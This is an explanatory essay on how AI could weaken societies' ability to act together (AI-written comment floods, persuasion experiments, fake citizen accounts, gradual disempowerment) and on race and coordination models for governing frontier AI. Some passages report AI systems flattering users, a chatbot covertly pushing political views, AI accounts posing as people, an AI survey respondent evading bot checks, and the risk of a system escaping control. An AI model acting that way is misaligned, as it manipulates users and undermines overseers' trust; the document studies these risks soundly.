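A better test would measure how long governments take to respond when the same new problem reaches many countries at once, as the pandemic did in 2020 and the jump in energy prices did in 2022. Researchers would record when each government first adopted a binding measure, whether it funded and enforced it, and how soon it fixed obvious mistakes. They would compare each country's response with its response to an earlier shock, such as the financial crisis of 2008. If, for example, backsliding countries had slowed from ten months to sixteen while the rest went from ten to eleven, that would suggest that backsliding delayed responses by about five months.

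The same data could show whether polarization slows governments down, since *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) estimates polarization for 92 countries over 49 years. Researchers would also need records of repeals, budgets and inspections to supplement the existing lists of new laws, because a government can dismantle a policy without adopting a new one.

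## How could AI weaken a society's ability to act together?

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in a draft paper that AI safety depends on working institutions. They describe government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, people tell institutions what they want by voting, protesting, suing or writing to them. In the processing stage, officials weigh this input and decide. In the feedback stage, they publish the decision and their reasons, so that people can challenge it and know what to ask for next. For example, a council completes all three stages when it hears complaints about a dangerous junction, chooses traffic lights over a roundabout and explains its choice to residents.

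Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways in which AI could break this loop.

| Failure | What AI changes | Stage most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people write and think with a few similar models | Input |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised chatbots back up what each user already believes | Input |
| Congested bureaucracy | Comments, appeals and complaints cost almost nothing to write | Processing |
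| Epistemic flood | Making a plausible claim gets much cheaper than checking it | Processing |
| Unauditable authority | Officials rely on systems whose reasoning nobody can verify | Feedback |
| Normative centralization | Governments buy models with the developer's values built in | Processing |
| Power concentration | Institutions need fewer people to work, pay and obey | All three |

Most of these effects would occur even if every model behaved exactly as its maker intended. For example, a model could help a million people write to the same office without doing anything wrong in any single conversation.

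### How good is the evidence?

There is reasonable evidence that models narrow the range of ideas. Their writing varies less in content than people's does, and in a 2023 experiment, people who wrote with a model that favoured one view moved towards that view. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, asked models to comment on draft US regulations and compared the results with the public's comments. Only 18 to 30% of the models' feedback matched real comments. Most models leaned towards the government's view, agreeing with up to 68% of the claims from government commenters and as few as 26% of those from labour unions. A union member who asks a model what is wrong with a draft may therefore get an answer closer to the government's view, although the model will probably write a decent letter if told what to argue.

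The evidence that AI reinforces people's beliefs is weaker. Chatbots do flatter people, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model because it agreed with users too readily. But this doesn't show that users' beliefs harden as a result. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that earlier fears about online "filter bubbles" were overstated. Chatbots can also weaken beliefs. Across nine trials, conversations with AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

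In the best-known example of an epistemic flood, a robocall in January 2024 used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to tell an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters to "save" their vote for November instead of voting in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar, but investigators in several states had to trace the source. Biden won the primary easily, so the clearest harm was the effort spent responding to the call.

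The concern that AI could hold authority nobody can audit rests partly on research showing that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match how it reached its answer. Nobody can yet cross-examine a model about why it refused someone a benefit, as they could an official. However, the number of decisions a system makes may matter more than its opacity. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a crude but easily understood averaging formula to unlawfully claim about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 welfare recipients in the 2010s. Stopping it took years of appeals and a court case.

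The argument that AI could cause normative centralization rests mostly on who supplies the models. Few countries can train a leading model themselves, so a ministry that buys one also gets the developer's rules about what the model will refuse and which views it treats as reasonable. A government with enough computers and staff can instead adapt an openly released model. No study that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite measures how much developers' rules have changed any government's decisions.

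### A flooded consultation

To illustrate congested bureaucracy, suppose an agency proposes a fee on new gas heaters in a region of a million adults, of whom 600,000 support the fee and 400,000 oppose it. Writing a letter takes an evening, so only one person in a thousand does it. The agency gets 600 letters in favour and 400 against, which happens to match the split in public opinion. Reading them at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours.

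Now a heating industry group emails the opponents. One in twenty clicks a link, types a sentence about why they object, and approves a letter that an AI writes from it. All 20,000 letters are different, polite and lawful, and each comes from a real person who means it.

1. The agency now has 21,000 letters, and 97% of them oppose the fee, although most residents support it.
2. Reading them would take 5,250 hours, or about three years of one person's work. The agency may be legally bound to consider them all.
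3. Staff used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared a lot. They could also spot a campaign because its letters were identical. Neither clue works any more.
4. If the agency throws out letters that look AI-written, it silences 20,000 real people. If its detector also wrongly flags a tenth of the other letters, it silences another 100 who wrote their own.
5. Whatever the agency decides, supporters notice that their 600 letters were hardly visible, so next time their side buys the same software. The agency responds with identity checks or a fee, and people with little time or money stop writing.

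The last step resembles the coin game because each side has good reason to send more letters, but the consultation becomes less useful to everyone when both do.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes AI software that groups comments by the issue they raise, so that the agency answers each argument once. If the 21,000 letters contain thirty distinct arguments, the agency writes thirty replies. But then the software's mistakes determine whose arguments the agency considers, and the agency still can't tell from the groups how many residents really oppose the fee. A consultation isn't supposed to be a vote, so an agency that considers only the quality of the arguments should be fairly safe, but elected board members tend to count the letters on each side.

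In June 2025, southern California's regional air quality agency proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually received only a handful of comments on an item. This time, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, more than 20,000 opposing comments arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5.

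This case was less clear than the imagined one. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency contacted about 175 of the people named as senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they had not written the emails. The agency never established that AI wrote them. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor who had threatened to sue. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but nobody can tell whether they changed the result.

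California has since passed a law under which an AI system is not a "person" for the purposes of public participation. The governor approved it on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Civil liberties groups objected that it would create barriers without doing much about fraud, and a California Assembly committee proposed protecting people who use AI to help them take part. Such a law may stop a bot that files comments by itself, but it would do little about the 20,000 heater owners because they are all people.

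### How common is flooding?

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports 84 cases in 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests. These include planning consultations in Britain and lawsuits in German social courts, where some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In most cases people used a chatbot to write and did the rest themselves, usually in good faith.

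The damage so far has been moderate, and governments have mostly coped, though some of their methods are crude. Authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed consultation responses in batches, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work, but fees and in-person appointments shut out poorer people first. Their method cannot show that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT existed, and it misses any surge that nobody publicly blamed on AI.

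Government consultations were already attracting floods of comments before AI writing tools became common. In 2017 the US communications regulator received about 25 million comments on a single proceeding about internet rules, many of them from organised campaigns. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 American agencies between 2016 and 2026 and found that about 30% showed specialised knowledge. When an agency added a new provision to a final rule, it had taken wording directly from 26% of the comments matched to that provision. Most of the study period predates the widespread use of AI writing tools, so these averages could hide a recent decline. They still suggest that consultations can remain useful when many of the comments are poor.

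### If institutions need people less

The seventh failure, power concentration, would matter even if every consultation worked perfectly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's work, taxes and obedience. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

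Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue by taxing what ordinary people earn and spend. If half of them stopped work in protest, it would lose 40% of its revenue. If AI companies paid 80% and ordinary people only 20%, the same protest would cost it 10%. The government would lose far less by ignoring the protesters, even though they would have the same right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

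Armies and police forces are a second check. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would make rulers less dependent on soldiers and police. The third check is the discretion of judges and officials, who can soften a harsh rule when they apply it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of decision-making. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and governments that hold back fear falling behind their rivals. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence the laws that might restrain them. Even if no AI rebels or misbehaves, people could end up comfortable but powerless, or unable to afford land and energy that AI-run businesses can use more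 profitably.

How much of this follows depends on whether votes still protect people whose work nobody needs. Pensioners are an encouraging example. Most don't work or serve in the army, and they cost the state a great deal, yet democracies treat them rather well because they vote in large numbers. However, they live among workers who expect to grow old and so have their own reason to support them. Oil states are an imperfect comparison too, because many were undemocratic before they found oil, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one.

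Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. In these scenarios, each change makes the next one easier and meets little resistance. Historically, however, people have resisted. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled and may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička also doubts that the change would be uniform, since Europe, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers very differently.

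This is a fair criticism of how smooth the story is, but it doesn't show that people would win. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers and made their crime punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the next such protest might face a government that needs neither the protesters' work nor human soldiers. Jedlička's alternative is also little comfort to anyone worried about coordination, because it includes possible organised conflict between people who live off AI and people displaced by it. That conflict could begin before the most advanced systems arrive, because people expect them.

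### Persuasion in experiments

AI is already better than skilled people at changing minds in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

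In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

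These effects mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had practically disappeared. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After a month of ordinary use, they randomly assigned the voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic of conversation allowed. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive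 conversation with it at the end of the eight weeks.

The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by about 1 point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just large enough to detect and about a tenth the size of the open one.

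### Why the effects shrink

A rough way to get from an experiment to a whole society is

average change = share of people reached × change in those reached × share of the change that lasts

Suppose a tenth of voters have a conversation like the ones in Hackenburg's experiments, it moves them 13 points on a 100-point scale, and a seventh of that shift remains on election day. The average shift across all voters would then be less than 0.2 points, and some of that would cancel out if the other side used the same technology.

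The covert chatbot lost most of its persuasive power because it rarely raised basic income and said little about it when it did. It mentioned the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the chatbot did raise the topic, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who heard the argument more often were no more persuaded than the rest.

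A company could make its chatbot push users harder, but they would be more likely to notice. Participants found even this restrained version slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. An outside auditor could also detect the push by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions. However, the participants had used this chatbot for only a month, and the researchers had not trained it to persuade.

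### Elections

Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) ran persuasion experiments during real campaigns, including the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Conversations with a chatbot produced a shift of around ten points among voters who opposed a candidate. However, the researchers had arranged these conversations.

People seem to rarely discuss elections with chatbots unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterms. About 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only one in 10,000. With so many conversations, even a small share can involve many people, and a voter who asks for advice may follow it. Before the October 2025 election in the Netherlands, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots and found that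 more than half the time they recommended one of the same two parties.

Days before Ireland's presidential election that month, a fake news video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with 63% of the vote. The video might have mattered much more in a close contest, but neither the Irish nor the Dutch case gives an estimate of how many votes AI changed.

### Agents posing as citizens

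In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that one operator could soon run thousands of AI accounts that pass for ordinary people. Older bots repeated a script, which made them fairly easy to detect. The new accounts could join a community, pick up its slang, post at irregular hours, test which messages work and stay for years.

The idea that AI could weaken a society's ability to act together is mostly a forecast. Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election relied on human workers, and 1% of users saw 70% of its posts. Researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. AI removes the need for those workers, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the posts. AI accounts have posed as people in at least one real trial. In 2025 it came out that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted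 more than a thousand AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's users were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

Fake citizens could do harm without changing anybody's mind about an issue. If a hundred people independently estimate the cost of a bridge and are each typically wrong by 10 million, their average will typically be wrong by only about 1 million, because their errors partly cancel. But if the hundred are instead fake accounts run by one operator, their average can be wrong by any amount the operator chooses, and readers who think the accounts are independent will trust it far too much.

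### When small effects matter

In an evenly divided country, small shifts can decide who governs. If one voter in a hundred switches sides, the gap between two candidates changes by two points. In 2020 Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one point each, and losing all three would have left the electoral college tied. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users might therefore not need a large effect on each user to change an election's result.

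Institutions can also suffer when nobody's opinion changes. The 20,000 letters about gas heaters made the agency misread residents' views without persuading any residents. The California board would have been tied if one member of the majority had voted the other way.

Cooperation is especially vulnerable when people contribute only if they expect others to. In the town where 69 of 100 people would pay for climate protection if at least half the others did, suppose those 69 expect 55 people to pay. Then fake accounts posing as neighbours complain that nobody will really pay, and the 69 come to expect only 45, so they all stop paying. A survey of climate attitudes would show no change, and neither would an experiment that measured only opinions of the policy.

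An accurate count of how many people are willing to act would repair the damage, but AI can interfere with that too. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks online surveys use to catch bots and careless answers. Pollsters can still draw addresses at random and knock on doors, though this costs much more than an online survey.

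## What kind of coordination does governing AI require?

Countries' emissions cuts add together, so if one small country does nothing, the rest can make up for it by cutting slightly more. Many shared goods work differently. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other ways efforts can combine. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets, as when families on a low island each build the sea wall in front of their own house. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) includes examples of both. Polio can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it, while a single country could deflect an asteroid for everyone.

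Governing AI involves both weakest-link and best-shot problems. Preventing a catastrophic release is close to a weakest-link problem, because one developer that lets a dangerous system out can harm people everywhere, however careful the others are. Discovering how to make AI safe is closer to a best-shot problem, because one good method could serve every developer.

Suppose each developer independently avoids causing a disaster with probability 0.99, and each has a 30% chance of discovering an important safety method.

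| Developers | Chance that none causes a disaster | Chance that at least one finds the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 30% |
| 5 | 95% | 83% |
| 20 | 82% | 99.9% |

More developers therefore help with discovery and hurt with prevention. A single careless one also does a lot of damage. If a sixth developer with only a 90% chance of avoiding disaster joined the first five, the group's chance would fall from 95% to 86%. (Real developers are not independent. If they all rely on the same flawed method, they will tend to fail together.)

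Hirshleifer found that people provide too little of most shared goods, but that the shortfall is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a family that builds its flood wall lower than its neighbours' floods itself along with everyone else, so it has little reason to free-ride. Under the best-shot rule, a country that could deflect an asteroid may wait, hoping another will pay for the rocket. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, laboratory participants behaved much as this theory predicts.

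This is less encouraging for AI, because developers differ from the islanders in two ways. First, nobody knows how much caution is enough for an advanced AI system, whereas the islanders know roughly how high the sea comes. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) found that not knowing the required level was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can make up for one person who gives too little. Second, and more importantly, a developer that spends less on safety may get to market first, while an islander gains little from a low wall.

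### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this temptation. It has four variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- s is how much safety a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

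Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s, and the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster, where e is how much the team loses when a rival succeeds instead. When skill varies widely between teams (a large µ), it decides the race, and a team gains little by lowering safety.

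Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives 1 or more. With µ at 2 and e at 1, two teams would take every precaution, while five would each choose a safety level of only 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. Each team would prefer that all five took more care, but a team that did so alone would mostly hand the race to a rival.

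What the teams know about one another changes the result. These are the chances of disaster, again with µ at 2 and e at 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up. A leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3, because the runner-up then cannot overtake it even by giving up safety altogether. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that was 1 ahead would have no need to reduce safety at all.

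Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. Halving it would cut the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams that know no one's capability, including their own.

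Some of the model's assumptions fit 2026 fairly well. There are only a few leading developers, and they compete hard to be ahead. Others fit badly:

- The race has a finish line, after which the winner's AI settles everything. In practice, companies have kept overtaking one another.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster. A developer in fourth place with poor security could cause one too.
- Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do, and no government can intervene.
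- More safety always makes a team slower. Some safety work also makes a product more useful, since customers want a system that does what they ask.

Knowledge is somewhere in between. Companies can test one another's released models, but they know much less about the models their rivals use internally.

### When caution pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, argued that a race to cut corners is avoidable. Their case is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose two developers can each be careful or careless, and one of them gets these payoffs:

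| | The other is careful | The other is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 |
| Careless | 12 | 4 |

Each developer does better by being careless, whatever the other does, although both would prefer 10 each to 4 each. If lawsuits and lost customers cost a careless developer 3, the bottom row falls to 9 and 1. The free-rider problem then becomes an assurance problem, in which a developer does better by being careful if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If the cost were more than 4, each developer would do better by being careful whatever the other did.

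Askell and colleagues identify five things that favour cooperation, each corresponding to a number in this example: developers trusting each other more, gaining more when both are careful (10), losing less when the other cheats (0), gaining less by cheating (12), and losing more when both are careless (4). They also doubt that being first is always worth much. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and sometimes does better as a result.

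Their best evidence comes from other industries. Drug companies also gain by getting to market early, but they don't generally race to sell untested drugs, most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers penalise them for failures. Government backing also seems to matter when industries police themselves. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body, which can rely on a federal regulator to impose sanctions, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, which has no such backing.

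Markets and courts put less pressure on AI developers to be careful. Customers can't easily judge whether a complex system is safe, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Liability also deters too little when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. If a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $0.5 billion. Askell and colleagues accept that if AI progress came in sudden leaps, markets and courts would do little to make developers careful.

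A company has a different reason for caution if a disaster it causes would ruin it too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed at any time. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, so what happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

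Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead in secret before its rival responds. The difference comes mostly from timing. In the 2013 model, a team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead it to take more risk. In the newer model, firms can react to one another, but they need to see what their rivals are doing. Real developers make new decisions every month, so the newer result is probably the better guide, and it supports letting outsiders inspect internal models.

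Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also took their opponent's last move into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Responding to an opponent's moves resembles conditional cooperation, but the effect of falling behind is dangerous because someone is behind in any race.

### One careful developer or a rule for all

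*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule would add to what developers do by themselves. The estimates cover the period in which AI goes from automating the work of AI engineers to surpassing the best human scientists. In the main scenario, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set at the level best for the three labs together, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. Even a rule that could delay the labs by at most a year would reduce the risk to 47%.

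The gap arises because each lab counts only part of the danger it creates and also wants the prize for leading. In the model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is what a month's delay costs in discounted profits (0.25%), κ is how strongly an early arrival affects the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of what is at stake (one half). For three labs this comes to about 8.3%, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule no lab gains on another, so waiting a month is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by just 0.25%.

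A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce that speed. The results therefore don't measure how dangerous AI is, but they do show how a few companies, each acting sensibly from its own point of view, could move several times faster than they would if they chose their speed together.

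### How AI differs from climate change

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is easier to govern than the climate in some ways and harder in others.

| | Climate change | Frontier AI | For AI, this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive actors | Nearly 200 countries, though a few emit most | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries | Easier |
| Key inputs | Fuel that people burn almost everywhere | Advanced chips and large data centres | Easier, for now |
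| Speed | Decades | Perhaps a few years or less | Harder |
| Checking compliance | Fuel use gives a good estimate | Chips are countable, but their use is hard to see | Harder |
| Agreement about the danger | Broad among scientists | Much concern, but no agreed size | Harder |
| Who loses from restraint | Fuel producers, their workers, drivers | Investors, people waiting for the benefits, governments that fear rivals | Mixed |

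AI's biggest advantage for coordination is that it has few decisive actors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that America's AI leaders fitted around one table at the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord there on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Oil has far too many sellers and users for such a meeting. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that great powers might pay for some AI safety out of self-interest, as the biggest members of Olson's small groups do. It also warns that a power acting alone could make the race worse.

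No Chinese developers took part, so even the smallest useful group probably has to include two rival governments. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a contest between the United States and China, but concedes that private companies and smaller states may make it a game with many players. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, consider AI a harder problem than ozone depletion, partly because its actors are more diverse. Few organisations can build today's most capable model, but many more will be able to match it a few years later. In a weakest-link problem, the spread of a dangerous capability from five developers to twenty is serious even if all twenty are careful.

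The concentration of hardware production keeps the number of developers small. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chips with nuclear material: both have civilian and military uses, cost a great deal to produce, can be counted, and pass through a few chokepoints. These properties make it possible to control chips in a way that would not work for coal.

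The advantage may not last, because better algorithms keep reducing the hardware a given capability needs, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out. Suppose a rule covers any training run that uses more than 100,000 chips. If the number needed for a dangerous system halves every year, 12,500 will be enough after three years, and the rule will not cover it. Developers could also split one training run between several providers to keep each part below the threshold.

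Checking compliance is harder than counting chips. Data centres are difficult to hide because they are large and use a lot of power, but from outside, one used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Scientists could detect the banned CFC from eastern China because the gas was in the air, whereas a secret AI model leaves no such trace until somebody uses it. Inspectors would probably need access to the chips or to the company's records, which companies and armies will be reluctant to give.

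The speed of AI development makes coordination harder. The Kyoto Protocol came into force more than seven years after governments adopted it. If the 18-month scenario is even roughly right, an AI agreement that took as long would take effect long after the dangerous period. Governments would have to settle the rules in advance, without knowing exactly what they were regulating.

Experts are worried about AI but unsure how bad it could get. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 of them to rate 24 kinds of risk over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If governments and companies took no further precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance, among the highest. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths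 or just $100 billion in losses, so experts who gave the same number may have had very different events in mind. AI researchers also have nothing comparable to climate scientists' record of measured temperatures, because the disaster they are trying to predict hasn't happened.

This disagreement matters more than it would for emissions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back when they face a high risk of disaster, so a real company that thinks the danger is small will race even if it is wrong. But the experts also thought practical precautions would help, and once these were assumed, competition was no longer among the risks they gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe.

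As for who loses, slowing frontier AI would not close a mining town or raise the price of petrol. It would mostly deprive people of gains they don't yet have, which usually provokes less anger than taking something away. But the developers and their investors are few, rich and well organised, exactly the kind of group Olson expected to win. Patients might wait longer for a cure, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety rules could hold back development in poorer countries that did little to create the risk. A government that fears losing a military lead is the hardest case, because no obvious payment would make up for it. (A coal region will at least name its price.)

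### What one government can do alone

Governments can address many problems with AI without an international agreement. A problem is likely to be one of these if a single government's rules can reach whoever causes the harm and would still help if other governments did nothing.

Countries can mostly handle liability for AI without coordinating with others. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in France, French courts can hold the company responsible even if it is American, as long as it has assets in Europe or wants to keep selling there. Unemployment insurance, retraining and rules on how employers use AI to hire or dismiss people need even less coordination. If AI puts a translator in Lyon out of work, France can support that person whatever China does. Paying for such support may need some international cooperation on tax, but the global minimum tax already provides part of that.

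Technical standards require agreement among several countries or companies, but little enforcement. Once most developers use the same format for reporting accidents, for example, the rest will usually want to use it too. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) distinguishes such cases, in which individual and shared interests mostly coincide, from competitive races.

A government that hosts several leading developers can do more. The three labs in Gan's calculation are all in one country, so a national law could impose the common rule on them without a treaty. The law would stop them from racing one another, but they could still fear a foreign rival. Askell and colleagues also note that AI companies can often relocate. But a data centre and its power supply are much harder to move than a registered office, so the threat of relocation may be weaker than it sounds.

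International agreement is most needed when a harm crosses borders and one careless developer is enough to cause it. Examples include a system escaping its developer's control, a model helping someone make a pandemic virus, and a group stealing a dangerous model and removing its safeguards. Discovering safety methods depends only partly on international agreement. One rich government could fund the research alone, but a method protects people only from the developers that use it. Sharing the method may also give rivals useful capabilities, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, so the government that funded it may hesitate to publish it.

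## What would weaker capacity do to the response to AI risk?

Governments that want to make AI safer face the same five steps as the farmers with the silted canal, but AI changes much faster than silt builds up. Since 2019, the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish alone has doubled about every seven months (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Unmitigated?*, 2026). If that continues, agents will handle tasks about 1.8 times as long after a six-month delay, and nearly 11 times as long after two years. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, but a rule written for today's systems may not suit the ones in use when it takes effect.

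### Noticing the danger

Before outsiders can respond effectively to AI risk, they need to know what the strongest systems can do and what has already gone wrong with them. AI companies hold most of that information. A company that publishes an embarrassing test result may lose customers or face lawsuits, while everyone else benefits from the warning, so each company has a reason to free-ride by leaving the warnings to others. Weak institutions make this worse because nobody can require disclosure or check it.

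Saeri and colleagues read public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the top 1,000. General-purpose AI developers in the sample were much more likely to mention discrimination (85%) than misalignment (15%), meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost no company mentioned developers racing at the expense of safety, which the same group's panel of experts had rated among the most severe risks. A company may know about a risk and manage it without discussing it publicly. The sample also omits several leading developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange.

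A disclosure law could help. When Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to a study that Saeri and colleagues cite.

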